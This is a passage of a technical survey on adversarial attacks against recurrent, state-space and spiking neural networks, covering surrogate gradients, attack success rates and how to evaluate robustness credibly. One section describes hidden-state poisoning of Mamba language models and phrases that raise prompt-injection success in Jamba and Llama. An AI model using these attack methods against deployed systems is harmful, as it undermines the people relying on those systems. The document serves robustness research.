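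The attack changed the network's classification of all of the roughly 2,000 reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 of the 71.06 words per review. These were training reviews, which the network had classified with 100% accuracy, compared with 78.21% on test reviews. The attack could replace any number of words and did not have to preserve the meaning. One negative review began "I wouldn't rent this one", and replacing "I" with "Excellent" made the network classify it as positive.

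Papernot and colleagues also attacked a small recurrent network that turned one sequence of numbers into another. To alter one output step, they changed the input steps that had a strong effect on it and little effect on the other output steps. In their example, changes at input steps 4 and 6 altered the outputs at steps 5 and 8. They reported no success rate.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made the LSTM-based speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as phrases of their choice. They optimised the change to the whole recording at once:

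$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x + \delta,\, \text{target phrase}) \quad \text{while the peak of } \delta \text{ stays below a loudness limit}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for the target phrase and $c$ sets its weight. Whenever they found a solution, they lowered the loudness limit and continued, for up to 5,000 iterations. They attacked 100 recordings with ten target phrases each and succeeded every time. On average the change was 31 decibels quieter than the original, with a peak about 3% as high as the recording's. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card.

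This was a strong attack, adapted to the whole recogniser, including the step that converts sound into frequencies. The single-step FGSM could cause a wrong transcription, but not one the attacker had chosen. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the frequency conversion and the many LSTM steps, which together make the output far from linear in the input. This limits how far Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from linearity applies to speech. The altered recordings no longer worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

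Vanishing gradients were less of an obstacle in both studies, probably because every input step had a short path to the loss. The review classifier averaged its states over all words, and DeepSpeech outputs letter probabilities for 50 frames per second.

### Computing the attack as the input arrives

All the attacks above need the complete input. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead compute each change from the current input and the network's current state. They treat the network as a dynamical system that the attacker steers, and approximate its update by a differential equation $dh/dt = f(h, x)$. The attacker chooses a function $V$ of the state that falls as the network settles on the correct class, and pushes it up at every step:

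$$\delta_t = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(\tilde h_t, x_t)^{\top}\, \nabla V(\tilde h_t)\big)$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is the state under attack. The formula contains no product over later steps, so no gradient has to survive a long journey back through time. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the recording is. The disadvantage is that the attacker always takes the best immediate push and cannot tell whether a later input will undo it.

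A variant of the attack tries to drive the attacked state away from the state $h$ that the clean input would have produced. The difference $e = \tilde h - h$ follows

$$\frac{de}{dt} = A\,e + B\,\delta$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the network changes an existing difference, and $B$ describes how a change in the input affects the state. Choosing $\delta = \alpha B^{\top} e$, with a small positive $\alpha$, adds $2\alpha\|B^{\top} e\|^2$ to the growth rate of $\|e\|^2$, and this term is never negative. Since $B$ depends on $\delta$, the attacker has to solve for $\delta$ by repeated substitution. Deka and colleagues also derive a second differential equation that tracks the solution, and this method ran more than four times faster.

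They prove that for any input there is a perturbation that makes the two states move steadily apart, provided that

$$\mu(-A) < 0, \qquad \text{where } \mu(M) = \lim_{\theta \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + \theta M\| - 1}{\theta}$$

holds for all times and differences. In words, the network must push any two states apart even without further interference. For the faster version they also require that $B^{\top} e$ is zero only when $e$ is. They call this requirement very mild when the state and the input have the same size, but the state was larger than the input in all four of their experiments.

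The condition on $A$ is much more demanding than it looks. For a plain recurrent network with tanh neurons, recurrent weights $U$, input weights $W$ and biases $b$, Deka and colleagues reduce it to an inequality equivalent to

$$\cosh^2(U_i h + W_i x + b_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} |U_{ij}| < U_{ii}$$

for every neuron $i$ and every state $h$ with entries between −1 and 1. No network can satisfy this. Some state always makes the argument of $\cosh^2$ at least as large as $U_{ii}$ in size, and $\cosh^2 u$ is greater than $u$ for every $u$. The reason is that tanh neurons flatten out near −1 and 1, where differences shrink. The inequality can hold in only part of the state space, so the theorem helps to explain how an attack can build up but does not guarantee one against such a network. Even where the condition holds, it guarantees diverging states, not a changed label.

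The experiments are better evidence that the attack works. It cut the accuracy of a plain recurrent network that read handwritten digits one row at a time from 96% to 61% when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, and to 30% when the limit was 0.1. Deka and colleagues also attacked a GRU that recognises activities from a wearable accelerometer and gyroscope, changing each reading by at most 0.15. Among signals that the GRU had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 100% of those for sitting and standing, 85% to 89% for the three kinds of walking, and 21% for lying down. Targeted attacks made the GRU classify every standing signal as sitting, but none as lying down. Deka and colleagues also showed examples of attacks on an LSTM that read film reviews, but gave no success rate.

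All of these were white-box attacks adapted to recurrent networks. For one artificial signal, Deka and colleagues compared their method with an optimised attack that used the whole input, and both fooled the network. They did not run PGD on the digits or activities, so their results do not show how much an attacker would gain from knowing future inputs.

### Attackers who must predict the input

Deka and colleagues' attacker reads each input and changes it before the network receives it. That is possible on a data link, but someone who adds noise to speech in a room can only affect later sounds. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, using a recogniser of ten spoken commands. The recogniser was a convolutional network, but the attacker used an LSTM to process the speech heard so far.

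They first searched each complete recording for good moments to play five noise bursts of 0.01 seconds. The search needed the recogniser's confidence scores but not its weights. They then trained the LSTM to predict those moments in real time from the part of the recording already played. At the loudest setting, the real-time attack succeeded on up to 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the search. For most volumes, its success rate was 30% to 50% of the search's.

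Much of this gap may come from imperfect learning rather than missing information. The LSTM's bursts were off by 0.1135 seconds on average, and its predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds after it had received all the audio. A better-trained attacker might therefore do considerably better. The noise was audible, and the experiments did not account for how sound changes as it travels through a room.

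Speed is another obstacle. *ROOM* (2022) points out that attacks computed separately for each input are too slow for fast audio or video streams. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) predicts the attack far enough ahead to cover the time needed to record the input, compute the attack and play it. The network's output did not affect its next input in any of these studies, whereas a recurrent robot policy's output does.

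### Time series and state-space models

Many attacks on forecasting networks are image attacks with a different loss. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reviews examples, including FGSM and an iterative version of it on LSTMs and GRUs, and PGD on an LSTM that forecasts wind power. These attacks compute a separate change for each input sample. But a forecaster usually reads a sliding window, so the same reading appears in many samples, and an attacker who tampers with a sensor can give each reading only one value. Tests that ignore this constraint may overstate the danger.

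Weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, attacked SpaceTime, a state-space model that forecasts time series. They limited the attacker with an alarm that sounds when the forecast error becomes too large. They compared a PGD attack, which had full access to the model and stopped at the first alarm, with an attack that rescaled the whole input to a size calculated to stay just below the alarm threshold. On a series of US births, the average error was 379.1 without an attack, 379.5 under PGD and 922.4 under rescaling.

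By the checks for gradient masking, this means the PGD attack was poor, not that the model was robust. Anand and Pappas found that the result depended strongly on PGD's step size. The rescaling attack needs no access to the model, but its formula uses the true future values that the model is meant to forecast. A real attacker would have to estimate these values.

They also derive the worst case exactly for a simplified model with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and no nonlinear parts. The forecast is then $y = Hu$ for an input $u$ and a fixed matrix $H$, and the largest error from a change of total size 1 is

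$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 1} \|H\delta\|_2 = \sigma_{\max}(H)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(H)$ is the largest factor by which $H$ can stretch an input. The entries of $H$ contain powers of the matrices that update the state. If one of these matrices has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in size, the bound on the error can grow exponentially with the length of the input. In small trained models the error did rise with input length. However, the encoders in that test were stable, with largest eigenvalues of 0.87 to 0.93, so the test is weak support for the exponential growth.

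Mamba's input also controls how quickly its state fades. According to *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024), errors may explode in models whose parameters depend on the input, while models with fixed parameters have an error bound that depends on those parameters. An attacker can use the fading to erase what the model has stored. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, show that a short run of suitable tokens (words or parts of words) shrinks the old state geometrically and writes new content over it. After six tokens found by a simple search, the first layer's state was almost the same whether or not other text had come before. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, cite such attacks as a reason to seek guarantees that cover inputs of any length.

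### Comparisons with transformers

Le Mercier and colleagues made the closest comparison between a recurrent language model and a transformer. They tested Mamba, the recurrent model, and Pythia, each with 2.8 billion parameters and trained on the same data. The models read a scientific abstract, a short phrase intended to erase Mamba's memory, and six other abstracts, and then answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, seven handwritten phrases reduced Mamba's score from 0.242 to an average of about 0.09. Five of the seven had a statistically significant effect.

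Pythia's score didn't fall on average, but it started at only 0.033. The researchers therefore added SmolLM3, a transformer that started with a perfect score, and its score stayed at 0.98 or above. However, SmolLM3 had been fine-tuned to follow instructions and Mamba had not, and the researchers knew of no comparable Mamba model that had. The phrases were also a weak attack because the researchers wrote them without using the models' weights. The same phrases had mixed effects on Mamba's second version, but the researchers used a targeted search to find others that reduced its score to zero. They did not run a search designed for the transformers.

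Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers with 52 billion parameters, withstood the handwritten phrases, but similar phrases made it more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text within the input gives the model new instructions. A combination of phrases raised the injection success rate from 49% to 74% for Jamba and from 40% to 51% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer, but lowered it from 27% to 17% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. One phrase, a fake completed answer, multiplied the success rate by about 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama when used alone. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the memory test of a problem specific to Mamba.

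*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that, on financial data, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 raised Mamba's squared error about 17-fold and a transformer's less than twofold. FGSM takes only one step. The paper does not rank the two models because neither had any real skill at predicting returns.

The results differ for image classification. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024), the state-space model VMamba was more accurate under FGSM than Swin, an image transformer, by 14.8 percentage points for the smallest models and 4.1 for the largest. Under PGD, the largest VMamba led by 12.2 points. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) also found an advantage for the smaller models, but PGD reduced the accuracy of all of them almost to zero.

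*Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder* (2026) tested a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer on data from automated driving systems. Under one type of corruption, their scores fell by 0.060, 0.071 and 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tests with random noise do not show how the models compare under attack, because an attacker who follows each model's own gradients could still find much larger differences between them.

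## Attack experiments on spiking networks given images

A spiking network has no useful exact gradient, so a white-box attacker has to choose a surrogate gradient. A poor choice can make a vulnerable network look safe. Several early studies reported that spiking networks were inherently more robust than ordinary ones, but later attacks with better surrogates have undermined much of the evidence for that claim.

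### The early claim of inherent robustness

*A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Panda and colleagues, 2019) compared three nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network reached 89.5% accuracy. A spiking network converted from an ordinary one, with neurons that had no leak, reached 85.6%. A third, trained directly with spikes and leaky neurons, reached 87.1%.

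To attack a spiking network, Sharmin and colleagues copied its weights into an ordinary network with the same layout, replaced the input spikes with their average rates, and ran FGSM or a short iterative version of it on the copy. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM cut the ordinary network's accuracy by 27.8 percentage points, the converted spiking network's by 43.5 and the directly trained spiking network's by 35.5. The spiking networks did worse in this white-box test, as in most of the others. They did better when all three networks were tested on the same adversarial examples, made on a separately trained network. Sharmin and colleagues suggested that the randomness of the spikes and the neurons' dynamics over time might explain this resistance.

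Their white-box attack was probably weak. Running the iterative version for two, five or seven steps made little difference, although more steps should help an attacker with good gradients. The borrowed gradient also suits a converted network better than a directly trained one, because conversion is meant to preserve what the ordinary network computes. This may partly explain why the converted network looked less robust.

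Later work gave two further reasons to expect robustness. One is the noise of rate encoding (also called Poisson encoding), and the other is the leak, which makes a disturbance fade. Bu, Ding and colleagues summarise both in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, computed gradients in the spiking network itself and reported attack success rates above 99% in most cases. They still concluded that spiking networks were more robust than ordinary ones. When they gave an ordinary and a spiking network the same layout, attacks on the spiking one needed larger changes to the input, and examples made on the ordinary network fooled the spiking one less than 12% of the time. But they used a different attack on each type of network, so the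 larger changes may partly reflect a less efficient attack.

### How the surrogate's shape affects an attack

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a finished network contains weights, leaks and thresholds but no surrogate. Its developer used one in training, but the network doesn't need it to classify images. Attackers may not know which surrogate the developer used, and they have no reason to prefer it if another works better.

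The arctangent curve $g(u)$ introduced earlier, with $u$ the distance from the threshold and $\alpha$ the sharpness, shows the trade-off:

| Distance from threshold | $g$ for $\alpha = 2$ | $g$ for $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The sharper curve approximates the spike more closely. Integrating it from far below the threshold gives a smooth version of the neuron's output. At 0.5 above the threshold, where the real output is 1, this smooth version is 0.98 for $\alpha = 20$ but only 0.82 for $\alpha = 2$. However, the sharper curve passes much less gradient through neurons that are not close to firing. Ignoring the weights, a path through five layers of neurons, all 0.5 from their thresholds, multiplies the gradient by about 0.002 with the flat curve and by about $10^{-7}$ with the sharp one.

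PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinkage affects the attack only when it differs between paths, as it does here. With $\alpha = 20$, a neuron 0.05 from the threshold gets about 71 times the weight of one 0.5 away, compared with 3.4 times for $\alpha = 2$. A sharp surrogate therefore directs the attack at the few neurons that are already about to flip and gives almost no weight to those that a somewhat larger change within the budget would flip. A flat surrogate includes those neurons but gives a wrong estimate of how the loss responds. Either error can cause gradient masking, which comes from the attacker's method rather than any strength of the network.

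### Attacks built for spikes

Liang and colleagues encountered an extreme form of this problem. Their surrogate was constant within a window around the threshold and exactly zero outside it. In networks trained with a squared-error loss, every entry of the input gradient was zero at the first step for 436 of 500 handwritten digits and 103 of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. An ordinary gradient attack would have left these images unchanged and therefore failed on them.

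The attack handles both zero gradients and the mismatch between continuous gradients and binary spikes. It picks input spikes at random, with higher probability for larger gradients, and keeps only the sign of each gradient. It discards changes that would take a spike value outside 0 and 1. For an image, it then averages the remaining changes over the time steps and adds the result to the pixels. If the whole gradient is zero, it randomly flips a small share of the input spikes (5% in the recommended setting) and tries again from there.

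A second obstacle showed even more clearly that an attack can fail even when the network is not robust. On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks succeeded 99.7% of the time against a network trained with squared error but only 40.5% of the time against one trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Liang and colleagues noticed that neurons in the second-to-last layer of the cross-entropy network fired more as the attack went on. They raised that layer's firing threshold, but only in the copy they used to compute the attack. The success rate against the unmodified network then rose to about 100%.

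#### Using firing rates

Bu and colleagues instead avoided backpropagation through individual spikes. They first tested whether spike timing mattered by randomly shuffling the order of each neuron's output spikes. For a leaky network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%, and results were similar for five other networks. The number of spikes evidently carried most of the information that these networks used to classify images.

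Their rate gradient approximation attack (RGA) therefore treats each neuron as a unit with an average input $I$ and a firing rate $r$. Between neuron $j$ and a neuron $i$ in the next layer, the chain rule becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\,\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial I_i}\,\frac{\partial I_i}{\partial r_j}$$

with a sum over all such neurons $i$. There is one factor of $\partial r / \partial I$ per layer and none per time step, so nothing can vanish over time. The factor comes from the curve that relates a neuron's firing rate to a constant input. With a threshold of 1 and a leak of 0.9, an input below 0.1 never makes the neuron fire, so the true slope there is zero, and it is infinite just above 0.1. Bu and colleagues replaced the curve with straight lines. Their slope is 0.2 up to an input of 0.1, about 0.52 from there to 2, and zero beyond.

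This raised the success rate of single-step attacks with a budget of 8/255 from 89.9% to 94.4% on a leaky 11-layer network, and from 84.2% to 92.9% on a 17-layer network. Five-step PGD succeeded more than 99% of the time with either gradient, so its results can't show which gradient is better. Bu and colleagues also compared an ordinary network that used coarsely rounded numbers with six spiking networks whose leaks ranged from 0.5 to 1. The one-step RGA attack succeeded more often on every spiking network than FGSM did on the ordinary one. They concluded that leaky spiking neurons give no advantage in robustness. In a talk on the work, Bu (2023) warned that attacks through a surrogate may give "a false sense of security".

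#### Adding timing, and fitting the surrogate to the network

The shuffling test measured what a network needs to classify clean images, but an attacker may be able to exploit more than that. In *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024) found that spiking networks retain some information about timing as well as rate, and that the amount depends on the network's parameters. Their attack, HART, combines rate and timing information.

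*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* returns to surrogates and fits their width to the network under attack. Its potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) starts from a simple idea: nudge a membrane potential up and down at random and see whether the spike appears or disappears. If the nudges follow a normal distribution with the same spread $\sigma$ as the potentials themselves, the average effect is a bell curve of that width around the threshold. The attack then shifts the curve to the right by half of $\sigma$:

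$$g(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(u - 0.5\,\sigma)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The shift compensates for neurons firing much less than half the time. Most potentials lie below the threshold, and without the shift the attack would concentrate on them and mainly produce extra spikes. The attack uses a flat surrogate when potentials are widely scattered and a sharp one when they are tightly clustered, and it doesn't require knowing the surrogate used in training. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* reports a 100% success rate on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The derivation is only approximate because it assumes potentials are near their average, whereas the surrogate matters most near the threshold.

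#### A separate change at every time step

Most attacks on spiking networks average the gradient over time, because the attacker has one image and the network reads it at every step. *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* drops this restriction and perturbs each time step with its own gradient. To measure how sensitive the output is to step $t$, it compares the network's output probabilities $p$ before and after a small change $\epsilon$ in the input $s_t$:

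$$\text{KL}\big(p(y|s_t)\,\|\,p(y|s_t + \epsilon)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^{\top} F_t\, \epsilon$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The matrix $F_t$ is the average outer product of the gradient of $\log p$ with itself. No first-order term appears because the probabilities always sum to one. A small change alters the distribution most at steps where $F_t$ is large.

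For photographs, the attack assumes a different threat model as well as using a better gradient. A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values. If the network reads it for four steps, an attacker who can alter each step separately controls 12,288 values, and changing the image itself is the special case where every step gets the same change. Altering steps separately requires access to the data after encoding, which someone who can only show the network a picture does not have. Event-camera recordings already differ from step to step, and on them the attack beat standard PGD by up to 5%.

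### Transfer between networks

An attacker without the weights can still do harm, despite the low transfer rate that Liang and colleagues reported. That rate applied to examples made on ordinary networks, and Sharmin and colleagues had already found that examples made on spiking networks transferred better. In one series of iterative targeted attacks on their directly trained network, they raised the budget from 8/255 to 64/255. The loss of accuracy grew from 6% to 22% with examples from an ordinary network, but from 6% to 50% with examples from another spiking network.

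Bu and colleagues obtained much higher success rates with better attacks. Without access to the target's weights, their PGD attack with rate gradients fooled a 17-layer spiking network on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92.0% for PGD with an ordinary surrogate. The same attacks fooled their 11-layer network with random rate-encoded input on only 41.2% and 37.1% of images. The encoding may therefore explain part of the difference from Liang and colleagues, who also used random input. Anyone who relies on poor transfer should at least test against examples made on a spiking network with the same encoding, because an attacker can easily train one.

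### A surrogate that adapts during the attack

Wang and colleagues combined an adaptive surrogate with a new step rule, and their results are the clearest evidence that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. They begin by measuring how far a surrogate's signal has vanished at a given distance $x$ from the threshold:

$$G(x) = \int_{-|x|}^{|x|} g(t)\,dt$$

The total area under $g$ is 1, so $G$ is the fraction of that area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. When $G$ is near 1, the neuron is far into the tail of $g$, where almost no gradient passes. For the arctangent curve, $G(x) = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha |x|\right)$. At a distance of 0.5, $G$ is 0.64 for $\alpha = 2$ and 0.96 for $\alpha = 20$. With the exact derivative of a spike, $G$ would be 1 everywhere except at the threshold.

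A surrogate never rises with distance from the threshold, so $G$ climbs fastest at the start and then levels off. For a curve of this shape, the average of $G$ over many distances cannot exceed $G$ at the average distance. That gives a simple way to keep the average vanishing below a chosen limit $A$. For the arctangent curve, it is enough that

$$\alpha \le \frac{2}{\pi\,\mathbb{E}|u|}\,\tan\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right)$$

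where $\mathbb{E}|u|$ is the neuron's average distance from its threshold. The attack uses the largest $\alpha$ that this allows, since a sharper curve is more accurate. With $A = 0.87$, the limit is about 3.07 divided by the average distance. A neuron that stays about 0.5 from its threshold gets an $\alpha$ of 6.1, and one that stays about 0.05 away gets 61.

The average distance changes as the attack alters the image, so Wang and colleagues track it. Their adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) keeps a running average $M$ of the distance and another, $D$, of how much the distance deviates from $M$. At iteration $k$,

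$$M_k = 0.9\,M_{k-1} + 0.1\,|u_k|, \qquad D_k = 0.9\,D_{k-1} + 0.1\,\big||u_k| - M_k\big|$$

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\omega}{M_k + 1.5\,D_k}$$

The attacker finds the limit $A$ by search, and $A$ determines the constant $\omega$. Each neuron has its own $\alpha$ for every time step and every image, whereas PDSG computes its width from a whole batch of images. The term with $D$ makes the surrogate slightly flatter for neurons whose potential varies widely.

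The bound limits how much signal disappears on average. It does not guarantee that the gradient points towards the worst input, so the attack also needs a step rule that tolerates errors. PGD takes a full step even if the gradient's sign flips at each iteration. Stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD) keeps a running sum $m$ of the gradients $d_k$ and another, $v$, of their squares:

$$m_k = 0.5\,m_{k-1} + \frac{d_k}{\|d_k\|_1}, \qquad v_k = 0.8\,v_{k-1} + \frac{d_k^2}{\|d_k^2\|_1}$$

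$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x_k + \text{clip}\left(\eta_k\,\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k} + \xi},\; -\eta_k,\; \eta_k\right)\right)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the step size, $\xi$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the clip keeps each pixel's step between $-\eta_k$ and $\eta_k$. Gradients that alternate in sign largely cancel in $m$ but still add up in $v$. In the long run, a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign moves three times as far per step as one whose gradient has the same size but flips sign at every step.

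### How much robustness remained

Success rates in these papers have different denominators. Liang and colleagues counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The percentages of Bu and colleagues fit the same rule. For example, 86.2777% is 8,029 of the 9,306 images that one network classified correctly. Wang and colleagues do not define their success rate, but it appears to be the share of all test images that the network misclassifies under attack, including those it already misclassified. On their event-camera data, every rate is a multiple of 0.1%, as a count over 1,000 recordings would be. For one network, the success rate exceeds the clean accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the count includes recordings misclassified before the attack. If so, robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate.

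Wang and colleagues tested networks adversarially trained with five-step PGD. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The baseline attack combines the surrogate used in training with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. The attacks ran for 100 iterations, or 50 for random input.

| Neurons and input | Clean accuracy | Success, baseline | Success, ASSG with SA-PGD | Robust accuracy left |
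|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky, 4 time steps | 78.7% | 75.4% | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| Leaky, 8 time steps | 79.0% | 70.1% | 79.7% | 20.3% |
| No leak, 4 time steps | 77.2% | 75.4% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Parallel, 4 time steps | 77.4% | 78.5% | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Leaky, 4 time steps, random input | 71.8% | 59.6% | 62.8% | 37.2% |

The standard leaky network's robust accuracy fell from 24.6% under the weaker attack to 11.6% under the stronger one. The attack success rate rose from about 69% to 85% when measured as Liang and colleagues would, only among images the network had classified correctly.

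The most striking case is the network of parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and whose potential at each step is a learned weighted sum of the inputs at all steps. Its robust accuracy under the baseline attack was 21.5%, only slightly below that of the leaky network, but almost all of this robustness was only apparent. HART did worse than the baseline on this network, with a success rate of 44.7% under APGD, probably because its formula assumes a particular kind of neuron.

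A better attack can also change which networks or defences rank as more robust. A 43-layer network had higher robust accuracy than a 19-layer one under the baseline (27.2% against 24.6%), but lower under ASSG with SA-PGD (8.6% against 11.6%).

With SA-PGD as the step rule, attacks succeeded on 75.1% of images using the training surrogate, 84.0% using an arctangent with one well-chosen fixed sharpness, and 88.4% using ASSG. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from replacing the training surrogate with a tuned fixed one. This change requires no adaptive method, and researchers could have made it in any earlier evaluation.

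RGA and PDSG did worse than the training surrogate under APGD in these tests (63.9% and 69.3% against 75.4%), although the papers that introduced them report the opposite. Wang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the earlier comparisons using ten or fewer iterations, which may have favored gradients that make fast early progress. The networks also differed, since Bu and colleagues attacked networks without adversarial training, on which nearly every iterative attack succeeds.

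Even the new figures are only upper limits on robust accuracy. The loss under ASSG began to level off only at about 1,000 iterations, ten times as many as were used for the table. Replacing the arctangent surrogate with a triangular one raised the attack's success rate on the leaky network from 88.4% to 89.5%, and sigmoid-shaped and bell-shaped surrogates raised it to within a few tenths of a point of 89.5%. The longer run of eight time steps may have made the network more robust, or it may have made the attack harder to optimise.

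These tests included no ordinary network, so they do not directly compare the robustness of spiking and ordinary networks. The ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues remained more accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, but it had a different, larger design. The comparison by Bu and colleagues is more relevant to the claim that spiking networks are inherently robust, although it used only single-step attacks.

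### Random input is still an exception

ASSG was the strongest attack in every setting except random rate-encoded input. There, with SA-PGD, HART succeeded slightly more often than ASSG, on 63.6% versus 62.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 81.2% versus 81.0% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These differences matter less than the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which stayed at about 36%, three times that of the same type of network with direct encoding.

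Part of this protection may be real. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* (Mukhoty, Alquabeh and Gu, 2025) identifies the noise that rate encoding adds to the input as a key reason for its robustness. A network that learns from noisy input has to tolerate small changes. It is also less accurate on clean images, by 7 points in the tests by Wang and colleagues. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same trade-off and proposes an encoding with adjustable randomness to reduce it.

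But noise also makes the attacker's gradient unreliable, because it changes with each run of the network. Attackers usually average the gradient over several random encodings of the same image, a technique called expectation over transformation. Wang and colleagues averaged ten per iteration. Bu and colleagues attacked a network with random input using the ordinary surrogate. Five PGD steps succeeded on 51.9% of images, compared with 55.0% for a single FGSM step. An iterative attack doing worse than its one-step version is a sign of a poor gradient. Simulating the network for twice as long during the attack, which averages out some of the noise, raised the success of their one-step rate-based attack from 58.0% to 60.5%. It is unclear how much of the remaining 36% would survive hundreds of averaged gradients and 1,000 iterations.

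### Networks trained by local rules

Some spiking networks learn by local rules, in which each connection changes according to the activity of the neurons it joins. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) studies these networks. This training never computes a gradient for the input. Liang and colleagues note that an attack need not depend on how a network was trained, and an attacker with the weights can still unroll the network and backpropagate through a surrogate gradient. Such an attack may fail simply because nothing in local training keeps potentials in the range where surrogates carry a useful signal, so an obvious further test is to make adversarial examples on a similar network trained by backpropagation and transfer them to the locally trained one.

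### What a credible evaluation needs

Five or ten PGD steps with the surrogate from training are no longer enough to evaluate a spiking network's robustness. The evaluator should tune the surrogate's sharpness for each network, try more than one shape, and run the attack until the loss stops rising, which can take 1,000 iterations. When the input encoding is random, each step should average over many encodings, and the evaluator should increase their number until the result stops changing.

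This is practical for image networks of the size in these studies. On one data-centre graphics card, Wang and colleagues ran 100 iterations on 256 images in 15.4 seconds with ASSG and 11.3 seconds with the training surrogate. At the ASSG speed, 1,000 iterations on a test set of 10,000 images take less than two hours, not counting the search for the best sharpness. Wang and colleagues have also released their code.

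Since no attack was strongest in every case, an evaluator should run several, including HART, a transfer attack from another spiking network and at least one attack that uses no gradients. An image should count as robust only if all of them fail. The checks for gradient masking described earlier also apply.

Papers should state whether the attack's success rate includes images that the network already got wrong, and whether the attacker changed the image once or changed the input at each time step separately. Showing that spikes themselves add robustness requires comparing the spiking network with an ordinary network that has the same layout and the same adversarial training, and attacking both equally thoroughly.

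## Attack experiments on event streams, sensors and chips

Since PGD's small steps do not work on a binary event grid, the attacker must choose which cells to flip, and testing every combination would take too long. A recording of 128 by 128 pixels with two polarities and ten time bins has 327,680 cells, so testing every pair of flips would take about 54 billion runs of the network.

The gradient can narrow the search. An empty cell can only go up by one and a full cell can only go down by one, so if $g_i$ is the loss gradient for cell $i$, flipping that cell should change the loss by about

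$$(1 - 2x_i)\, g_i$$

Yu and colleagues describe the usual pattern of these attacks, in which the attacker scores candidate changes, selects the best ones within the budget, and projects the result back to a valid event grid. The attack usually takes several rounds because each flip alters the gradient for the remaining cells. The scores are also approximate, since a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and a flip is the largest change a cell allows.

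### Adding and deleting events

Most of the experiments use three datasets. N-MNIST consists of handwritten digits recorded with a moving event camera, CIFAR10-DVS is an event version of CIFAR-10, and DVS-Gesture contains 11 classes of hand and arm gestures.

*DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early set of attacks that mostly worked by trial and error. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2025) reports that these attacks changed events along the border of the picture, in its corners, or at two pixels at a time, for the whole recording. Another attack followed the gradient. In a later comparison, it succeeded on 74% of N-MNIST recordings but changed 23% of all cells. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021)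 suggests this was because the method lacked bounds and rounding.

Büchel and colleagues' own attack, SpikeFool, adapts an image attack that changes only a few pixels. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current input. If $m(x)$ is the correct class's score minus the strongest rival's, the shortest step to the boundary is

$$\delta = -\,\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m(x)$$

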